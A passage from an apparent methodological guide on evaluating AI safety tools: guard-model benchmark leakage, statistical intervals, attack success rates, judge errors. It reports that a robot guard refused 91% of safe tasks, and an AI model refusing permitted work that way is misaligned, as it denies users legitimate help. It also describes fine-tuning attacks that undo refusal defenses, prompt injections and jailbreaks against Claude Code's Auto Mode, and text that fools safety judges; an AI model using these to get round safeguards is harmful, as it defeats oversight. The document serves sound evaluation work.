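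These figures are hard to compare because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A tool that never flags anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a 31-point drop unrelated to leakage. The difference in the share of harmless prompts seems to explain almost all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop, since Young's percentages imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. It doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because that model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones.

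Even that drop may not come from leakage. Young wrote the new prompts in a more disguised style than most of the public ones, and acknowledges that the results can't prove that any model trained on the public prompts. Outsiders can directly count how many test prompts appear in the training data only when a developer publishes that data. The cause may not matter much to a buyer, because a tool that catches 90% of familiar prompts but only a third of unfamiliar ones is risky.

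### Whose definition of harm

A detector's score may also collapse on new data because the new test measures something different. *GuardNet* (2026), which proposes its own detector, reports that a rival detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts. It calls this evidence of memorization. But the unseen prompts were plainly worded requests, half of them harmful, and ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injections. In tests reported in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, every attempt to extract a secret password, and none of the plainly harmful requests. We would therefore expect it to score zero on GuardNet's unseen prompts whether or not it had memorized anything.

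Two tools with the same purpose can disagree about what counts as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that guard models and datasets follow conflicting policies. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", for borderline items, which it counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Here are the 8B version's F1 scores on some benchmarks of English prompts.

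| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

ToxicChat's labelers evidently tolerated more than Aegis's did. Each mode does well on the dataset whose labelers used a similar standard for what counts as unsafe, so neither mode is better in general.

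The Qwen3Guard report's headline average of 90.0 is higher than the average for either mode alone because it takes the better mode on each benchmark, as a note under the results discloses. An operator has to pick one mode without knowing the right answers. With either mode fixed, Qwen3Guard averages slightly below the 87.0 of an existing guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (unrelated to the benchmark with eight domains). Its lead at classifying English responses is sounder, since even the smallest version in strict mode averages 81.6, against 79.9 for the best older model.

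### Harmless items that are too easy

A benchmark can measure the miss rate well without measuring false alarms well. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four guard models on 1,100 harmful medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions.

| Guard model | Harmful queries caught | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
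| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 46.0% | 0.2% |

For Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, the paper prints 97.5% and 98.5%, which don't match the counts beside them, so the table uses the counts. OpenAI's tool missed more than half of the harmful queries but flagged almost no harmless ones. It would have caught more harmful queries with a lower threshold, so we can't tell from these rates which tool is best at distinguishing harmful queries from harmless ones.

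The other three look good and fairly similar, but a guard model could separate many of the harmful questions from the harmless ones by style alone. The harmless questions came from medical licensing exams, while the harmful ones were written to sound like real requests for dangerous help. Kang and colleagues made this harder by generating harmless counterparts to their harmful items, on the same topic but with the intent reversed.

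Llama Guard 3 1B caught 44.6% of their harmful finance items. Its F1 of 46.9 implies that it also flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than chance. Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the harmful items and, by the same calculation, flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. The two models seem almost interchangeable on the medical test but perform very differently on this one. The harder harmless items are probably not the only reason, since the topic also differs and the two teams may have set up the models differently.

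Guards for robots are the most extreme case. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards for AI models that control a robot in a simulated household. Each guard's developers had reported strong results in their own setting. Wang and colleagues attached each guard to the same robot model and gave it 300 unsafe tasks, disguised by several kinds of jailbreak, and 300 safe ones.

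The RoboSafe guard let through only 7% of unsafe tasks, by far the best result, but it also blocked 91% of safe ones. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% with no guard. A test without safe tasks would have ranked RoboSafe first, even though it blocked safe and unsafe tasks at nearly the same rate. When the researchers averaged five equally weighted measures of protection, usefulness and speed, RoboSafe came last and Llama Guard, which reads only the text of the instruction, came first. An operator whose robot handles dangerous chemicals might reasonably weight the measures differently, but would still have little use for a robot that refuses nine in ten safe tasks.

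### When a narrow test is enough

Some tools are used in only one domain. A bank that wants to screen questions about finance can ignore a guard model's results on social media, so Granite Guardian 3B's F1 of 90.4 on finance is a better guide for the bank than the model's average over eight domains. Once the medical benchmark includes harder harmless questions, it is also a reasonable test for a hospital's chatbot.

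A narrow test is legitimate if the developer chose the domain before seeing the results and limits the claim to that domain. The test should also cover the whole domain. A medical benchmark made up only of questions about poisons would not support a claim about medical questions in general. The operator also needs a plan for requests from outside the domain, since people will ask a bank's chatbot about topics other than banking.

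### Running the check

The first step is to ask the developer for every benchmark it ran, including private ones, and which version and mode of the tool it used for each. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to adopt a similar rule that would bar companies from withdrawing a score after submitting a model. If the developer won't answer, the next step is to compare the benchmarks it reported with those in rival tools' papers. If most rivals report a benchmark that the developer left out, that is a reason to run it yourself.

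The next step is to search for near-duplicates between the training and test data. An exact text search takes little compute but misses rewording, so testers also turn each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for pairs that are close together. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this across its datasets and found that 10.5% of the items had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts.

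The next step is to recalculate the score without the test items that match training data. Suppose a tool catches 900 of 1,000 harmful test items, and 300 of the 1,000 have a near-duplicate in the training data. If it caught 297 of those 300, it caught 603 of the other 700, so its detection rate on new material is 86% rather than 90%.

Even after duplicates are removed, training and test examples can still come from the same source, so whole datasets should be kept out of training. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guard models, removed duplicates within and between datasets and kept nine datasets only for testing. Holding out a dataset may still not be strict enough if a similar one remains in training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the probe correctly classified 71% of plainly harmful requests when it trained without the dataset they came from, but only 45% when it trained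 without any dataset of such requests.

Buyers who can't retrain a tool can check for leakage by testing it on prompts written after its release. If a developer released a guard model in March, its training data can't include prompts first written in June, although it may include older prompts much like them. A few hundred recent prompts are worth collecting, because small sets give imprecise results. Young puts the margin of error for the 145 new prompts at about 8 points either way.

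The deployer should also relabel a sample under its own policy. For example, suppose a tool flags 90 of 100 harmful items and 5 of 100 harmless ones on a benchmark. A publisher of crime novels decides that 25 of the harmful items are acceptable fiction, including 20 that the tool flagged. Under the publisher's policy, the tool catches 70 of 75 harmful items (93%) but flags 25 of 125 harmless ones, so relabeling alone raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%.

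Relabeling can be partly automatic. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets and found that converting their labels to one scheme introduced errors. It had three language models relabel everything under a single policy, accepted the 20,133 items all three agreed on, and sent the rest to people. Deployers who copy this method should also have people check some of the agreed items, because three models can make the same mistake.

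Finally, the test set should include harmless items that are hard to tell from harmful ones. The most useful are requests that the deployer's own users might make. In the medical benchmark, Llama Guard wrongly blocked questions about palliative care and sedation in intensive care, and a hospital would want many more such questions in its test set. A bank could pair each request for help with laundering money with a compliance officer's question about how to detect it, then check that the tool blocks the request and allows the question.

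## Checking whether the result repeats

Suppose a developer trains a new guard model once, tests it once, and reports that it catches 90% of harmful requests, compared with 87% for the best older model. Both had the same tuning, and the test items were new to both. If the developer repeated the training and testing, the new model might lead by 5 points or trail by 1. How much a 3-point gain means depends on how much results vary between runs, and the developer can estimate only part of that variation from a single run.

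### Where the variation comes from

Training uses random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Changing the seed or the order of the training examples produces a slightly different model, even with the same data and settings. The trained model also normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word.

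Scores also vary with the test. A different set of 500 harmful requests would give a different score, and a different prompt format or testing program might too.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Testers can measure the noise in the answers by asking the same questions again. This doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, but testers can estimate that noise from how much the results differ between questions.

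A single run includes hundreds of questions, so it gives a fair idea of how much the score depends on the choice of questions. But it uses only one training seed, one data order and one test setup, so it can't show how much the score would change with different ones.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how much models' answers to the same harmful request vary. Larsen sent each of 876 requests to four small models 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labeling.

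These percentages make the problem sound worse than it is. If a request has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label on each try, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one unusual label over 20 tries. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in an average score. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from all 20 samples 92.5% of the time. The instability was concentrated in a few topics. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable by Larsen's definition (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label), while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore give noisier scores.

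### How often papers report uncertainty

Most papers that introduce language-model benchmarks don't report how much their results might vary by chance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language-model benchmarks, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that qualified. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That percentage is slightly uncertain because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately across the questions. The rate may also differ for papers that propose defenses, which the review didn't cover.

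The gap matters because random variation between runs can be as large as the reported gains. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a program for analyzing test results, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported difference between two models. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors report the uncertainty of every main score and justify the number of test items by the size of the difference it can detect.

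### A re-examination of two safeguards

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The developer can't force a classifier on a copy that runs on someone else's computer, and further training easily stops the copy from refusing harmful requests. Two research groups proposed defenses meant to survive such training. Rosati and colleagues reported that a model with their defense, RepNoise, still refused over 90% of harmful questions after further training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other defense, TAR, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge and prevent its recovery. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented it as the first method to hold up in the paper's own tests, which used 28 variations of attack.

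Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of those tests using the developers' released models and code, with the same data, settings and scoring. The main change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples and run each test five times with different seeds.

The retest of RepNoise covered three of the original training settings. At two of them, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as the same model with no defense. Turning the randomness off again reproduced the published figures.

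Re-runs of the attacks on TAR used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The defended model scored about 25% before any attack. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the re-runs, the highest of five scores for each of the three attacks was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR was applied.

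The published figures for TAR and RepNoise all lay within the range of the re-runs, and nothing suggests that either group misreported its results. Each had seen one outcome from a wide range. RepNoise's test also had no randomness because its seed was fixed, so repeating it would have given the same reassuring figure every time and been no more reliable than a single run.

A defense's worst run matters more than its average, because an attacker can repeat the attack. Suppose an attack breaks a defense in one run out of five. A developer who tests once has an 80% chance of seeing the defense hold, while an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of breaking it (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

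The results also depended on details of the setup. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used one, the attacks succeeded more consistently against both defenses. With an earlier version of TAR, changing only how the questions were formatted and how the answers were read raised the score from about 25% to over 45%, without further training. The newer version fixed that problem but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

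TAR's developers also summarized their results in a way that made the defense look stronger. Their main figure was an average over the 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of the same kind of training on the same data. The developers had found that two of the 28 largely broke the defense, but those two made up only 7% of the average.

Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often either defense fails, and two defenses can't represent the whole field. Qi and colleagues also never retrained the defenses, so their results show only variation in the attack and the test. A second training run of TAR might have produced a stronger or weaker defense.

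### Putting an interval on a rate

The uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items is the easiest to calculate. If a classifier catches a share p of n independent harmful items, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors. If it catches 80 of 100 items, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval is about 72% to 88%. If testers drew many sets of items and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

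This formula works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%, which are common in safety work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. If an attack succeeds 2 times in 100, the formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a rate can't be negative.

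Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval for 2 successes in 100 runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. Qwen3Guard detected 3 of Young's 10 new harmful prompts, which gives an interval of 11% to 60%. It detected about 90% of the public ones, and luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

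Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption by rewording one harmful request in ten ways or translating it into ten languages. If a classifier misses one version, it will probably miss others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each group of related items. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. On a math test that repeats its questions in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large.

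Published confidence intervals may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Comparing two tools on the same items

Two tools tested on different items may score differently because one set was harder. Testing both on the same items removes that source of noise and takes no extra work. Suppose tool A catches 450 of 500 harmful requests and tool B catches 435 of the same 500. If we treat these as two separate samples, the 3-point gap has a confidence interval of −0.9 to +7.0 points, so B could be the better tool.

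The individual results allow a more precise comparison. Suppose both tools caught 430 of the requests, both missed 45, only A caught b = 20, and only B caught c = 5. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The standard error here is about 1 point, and the interval shrinks to between 1.1 and 4.9 points in A's favor. A reader can do this calculation only if the paper reports the item-by-item results or at least b and c.

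In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Auto Mode uses a classifier instead of the user to decide whether each action may go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same ones. Auto Mode alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, so the gap is 75 percentage points, give or take 3. The interval would be wider if many testers saw the same command, but no plausible correction would erase a gap that large.

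### When no attack succeeds

When no attacks succeed, the usual standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A better upper limit is the success rate above which seeing no successes would be unlikely. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper 95% limit is therefore about 3/n. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, works well for n above 30.

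Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. To claim an attack success rate below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent attacks with no successes, or about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating zero observed harms as proof of safety and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

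Anthropic's announcement contains a good case for applying the rule. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to test Auto Mode against prompt injections. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. (The 720 appears to be the count for each model, since the 5.83% success rate given for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 42 out of 720.)

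The lowest rate this result supports depends on how correlated the ten runs of each scenario are. If the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is r, 720 runs give about as much information as 720/(1 + 9r) independent runs.

| Assumption about repeated runs | Independent attacks | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (r = 0) | 720 | 0.4% |
| Partly related (r = 0.5) | 131 | 2.3% |
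| Always the same result (r = 1) | 72 | 4.2% |

When every result is a failure, we can't estimate r from the data. A cautious reader should therefore use the 4% limit, at least until someone shows that repeated runs of such scenarios often differ. The limit is even higher for any subgroup. If half of the scenarios involved a web browser, for instance, the limit for browser attacks would be 3/36, or about 8%.

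Anthropic also reports a baseline for this test: with no added safeguards, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in Auto Mode. Even if Auto Mode made no difference, both successes would occur in the runs without safeguards a quarter of the time. So the test is good evidence that these Claude models resist these attacks, but very weak evidence that Auto Mode adds protection. The experiment with dangerous commands is much stronger evidence for the classifier, but it didn't test prompt injection.

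The attacks in the scenarios had been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and neither the 0.4% limit nor the 4% limit applies to attacks unlike the ones sampled. Soon afterward, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that a security researcher had tested three variants against Auto Mode, running each five times, and had succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts.

### How many items and runs a test needs

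The number of items should depend on the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller gives a formula for two models that answer the same n questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across questions of the true gap between the models, σ² is the average variance of a model's answers to one question, and K is the number of answers sampled per question. The first factor, about 7.85, gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

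If each classifier always gives the same verdict on the same item, the expression in the second pair of brackets is d − δ², where d is the share of items on which the two classifiers disagree. The table shows roughly how many harmful items are needed to compare miss rates in this case.

| Difference to detect | Tools disagree on 10% of items | Tools disagree on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
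| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |

A 2-point gain on 300 harmful requests would be supported only if the two systems being compared disagreed on unusually few of them. Comparing false alarm rates requires a separate set of about as many harmless requests.

When the model's answers vary, testers can also sample more answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, so after ten it is better to add new questions than more answers. Larsen suggests one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this can change the score. Testers should use the temperature the product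 will use.

Testing on more items doesn't reduce the noise from training, so researchers need more training runs. Suppose a guard model's true detection rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model catches about 90% of harmful requests, testing one trained copy on 1,000 items gives a total standard deviation of 2.2 points, and testing it on 10,000 still gives 2.0. Each method needs roughly 2 × 7.85 × s²/δ² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain to be detected, plus one because researchers have to estimate s from the same few runs. With s at 2 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 8 runs of each method, and a 5-point gain takes about 4.

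### When training can happen only once

Eight training runs are practical for a linear probe or a small classifier but not for a large model. A developer with one trained model can still repeat every step after training. Qi and colleagues did this with the released copies of RepNoise and TAR, and their results overturned the published conclusions. Testers should vary the seeds, the prompt format and the testing software, and report the worst result as well as the average.

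Developers can also train several small versions with different seeds and use the spread in their results as a rough estimate of the spread for the large model. This estimate may be too high or too low, since small models can be more or less stable than large ones. If the defense retrains only the last layer of a model, repeating that step with several seeds takes little compute, but it doesn't capture any variation from training the other layers.

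Another easy check is the null test, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Testers compare two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. If the testing procedure often reports a 2-point "gain" between a model and itself, a 2-point gain for a new defense deserves little trust. The null test measures only the noise in the answers and the scoring, and training would add more.

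A developer who has done a single training run should claim only that the resulting model did better, because another run of the same method might not. That claim is often all a buyer needs, since the buyer will use that exact model. If the developer retrains the model, even with the same method and data, the claim doesn't cover the new version, which needs its own test.

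## Checking how success was scored

Suppose two companies each report that their defense holds the attack success rate to 5%. One tried each harmful request once and had experts read the answers. The other tried each request 50 times and counted a success if any answer lacked a refusal phrase such as "I can't help". The second defense is probably much stronger.

An attack success rate depends on which harmful goals testers pick, the judge that decides whether an answer achieves a goal, and how testers combine the results of repeated attempts. Any of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points even if the defense stays the same.

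### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, which must specify what counts as success. Two rates are comparable if the probabilities behind them are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. If either condition fails, running more attacks doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong quantity.

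One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older one. But the new attack's rate was based on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the older attack's was based on a single answer. An attack that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two rates can't show which attack is better.

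A poor choice of goals can violate the second condition. A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and models answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, might violate it in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. A defense tested on goals like these gets credit for refusing harmless questions. Readers can check for this problem by reading a few dozen of the goals and seeing how many the undefended model answers without an attack.

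### How repeated attempts add up

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 1%, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63%.

The number of tries also changes how good a defense looks. Suppose a defense cuts the chance of success per try from 5% to 1% on every goal. With one try per goal, it prevents 80% of successes. With 100 independent tries per goal, the chance of at least one success falls from 99% to 63%, a cut of only 36%. Both figures are correct, but they apply to attackers who make different numbers of tries.

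The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is rarely true. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports single-try and repeated-try success rates for many attacks. One attack on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 11.9% of single tries and achieved 44% of the goals within 15 tries. The formula, which gives every goal the same 11.9% chance on each try, predicts 85%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead lets the chance of success vary between goals. The next table shows how much that variation matters for three imaginary defenses with the same single-try rate.

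| Chance of success per try | Rate with one try | Rate with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every goal | 1% | 63% |
| 2% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 1% | 43% |
| 100% on one goal in 100, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% |

A buyer can't judge from a single-try attack success rate how well a defense will hold up against persistent attackers. Testers have to try each attack repeatedly and report how often it succeeds within K tries, for several values of K.

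Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of an attack's apparent strength comes from repetition. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, many of which changed how random the answers were, and collected 49 answers per request under each setting. The single-answer success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes answers more random). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the answers became more random, because more requests then had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

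They then sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison without a jailbreak, 50 times each. At a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the 5-point gap is approximate. Still, a test that allows 50 tries per attack should also allow 50 tries for the plain request.

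Changing the number and arrangement of tries can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the same small model, and the first led 64% to 32%. After they changed the tries so that each attack had at most five answers per goal, the second led 66% to 16%. They used only 50 requests and didn't repeat the runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

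Some researchers count a goal as achieved only if every try succeeds, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does to measure how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time almost always succeeds at least once in ten tries but succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time. Tests of a defense should usually count a goal as achieved if any try succeeds, provided that attackers can retry freely and recognize a useful answer. If the operator bans accounts after three suspicious requests, a rate for three tries is more relevant than a rate for 100.

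### Word matching, classifiers, language models and people

The simplest judge is a program that looks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but an answer that doesn't refuse may still be no help to an attacker. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching and 2.7% according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

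Some testers score answers with a classifier trained on answers that people have labeled. A common one comes with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and checks whether an answer shows a specified harmful behavior. Other testers give a general-purpose language model written grading instructions. Both kinds of judge usually agree with people more often than word matching does. On 200 jailbreak attempts in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), word matching agreed with human labels 56.0% of the time, Llama Guard 72.0% and the HarmBench classifier 78.3%.

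Which judge is strictest depends on the attack. The trained classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used gave the first family of attacks a success rate of 62.7%, compared with 2.7% from the language model judge. For another attack, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the language model found 56. When they sent 50 unmodified requests to a model 100 times each, word matching counted 100% of the requests as successes, the classifier 80% and the language model 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

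Judges can also get the total nearly right while making many mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. In one set, people had labeled 73 of 330 answers (22%) as successes. Mu's percentages imply that the language-model judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark counted about 85 (26%), but about 30 of those were wrong, and it missed 18 real successes. The errors mostly cancelled here, but they might not on another model's answers.

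JADES, the most accurate judge in Mu's comparison, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It was right on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The JADES team built the first set, which may have favored JADES, but it also came first on the second.

People also make mistakes and may disagree about what counts as harmful. Human labels are still the best available standard, because the other judges are substitutes for a person reading the answer.

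### How judges do on unfamiliar answers

A judge's published accuracy is measured on particular models, attacks and writing styles. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers in other styles without changing whether they were harmful. People labeled the rewritten answers almost exactly as they had labeled the originals. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. Llama Guard 3 handled the stories about as well as the originals.

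In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested safety judges by adding a short passage before or after each answer without changing the answer itself. Putting a brief refusal before a harmful answer made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". A different opening did the same to 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts. No added text changed more than 1.2% of verdicts by gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a classifier from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini's grading instructions already included a warning about refusals followed by harmful detail, but a shorter version with an instruction to grade only the content cut its rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. Two people reviewed 100 changed verdicts from across the judges and confirmed that 90 were judge errors. The other ten came from wrong labels in the original benchmark.

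The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under several attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges did little better than guessing. In one case, correcting for wrongly counted successes moved an attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

The table puts these results for the HarmBench classifier next to those from other studies.

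| Study | Answers judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | 200 jailbreak attempts | 78.3% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100 answers in their original style | 83% |
| Eiras and colleagues | The same answers as stories | 75% |
| Mu | 400 answers, including refusals | 88.3% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests | 45% |

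The 45% is so low partly because people labeled only answers that another automated judge had counted as successes. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The classifier would have done better on a full set of answers, so "coin flip" exaggerates how bad judges are in ordinary use. But the hard cases matter most when two defenses have similar scores, since every judge will recognize the plain refusals.

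### When errors differ between defended and undefended answers

A judge with the same error rates on defended and undefended answers shrinks the gap between them but doesn't reverse it. If the error rates differ, the judge can create a gain or hide one. Chouldechova and colleagues express this with the formula

observed rate = t × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts.

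In their example, attacks succeed exactly half the time on two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured success rate is 46% on the first system and 60% on the second. Those figures imply that the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. If the second system were an undefended model and the first were the same model with a defense, the defense would appear to cut the success rate by 14 percentage points even though it had no effect.

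If the error rates were swapped, a defense that really lowers the success rate from 50% to 40% would appear to raise it. The undefended model would score 46%, and the defended one would score 0.9 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 54%.

Defenses can plausibly cause either error because they change how a model writes. A defended model may add refusals and disclaimers to answers that are still harmful, and some judges will then miss the harm, as GPT-4o-mini did. Other defenses make a model produce gibberish when it starts to answer a harmful request. Nguyen and colleagues found that judges may count incoherent text as a success, which would make such a defense look worse than it is.

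There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Luo and Han found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with their own labels on 82.0% of undefended answers and 90.0% of defended ones. The way they chose the answers could explain the whole gap. The percentages fit samples of 350 undefended and 150 defended answers, so the undefended sample probably included the four experiments they had picked because the automated labels looked doubtful.

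In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges scored the same stored answers. All four found that the defense reduced successful attacks, but the attack success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. When judges agree that a defense helps but report such different rates, the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size.

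### Correcting for a judge's errors

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, ranks models by how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. Its paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for the automated judge that scores the attacks. The judge uses a language model to score each answer for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. An answer must pass all three tests to count as a success. Team members labeled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 89.0%. It wrongly counted 8 of the 354 failures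 as successes (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 successes (23.6%).

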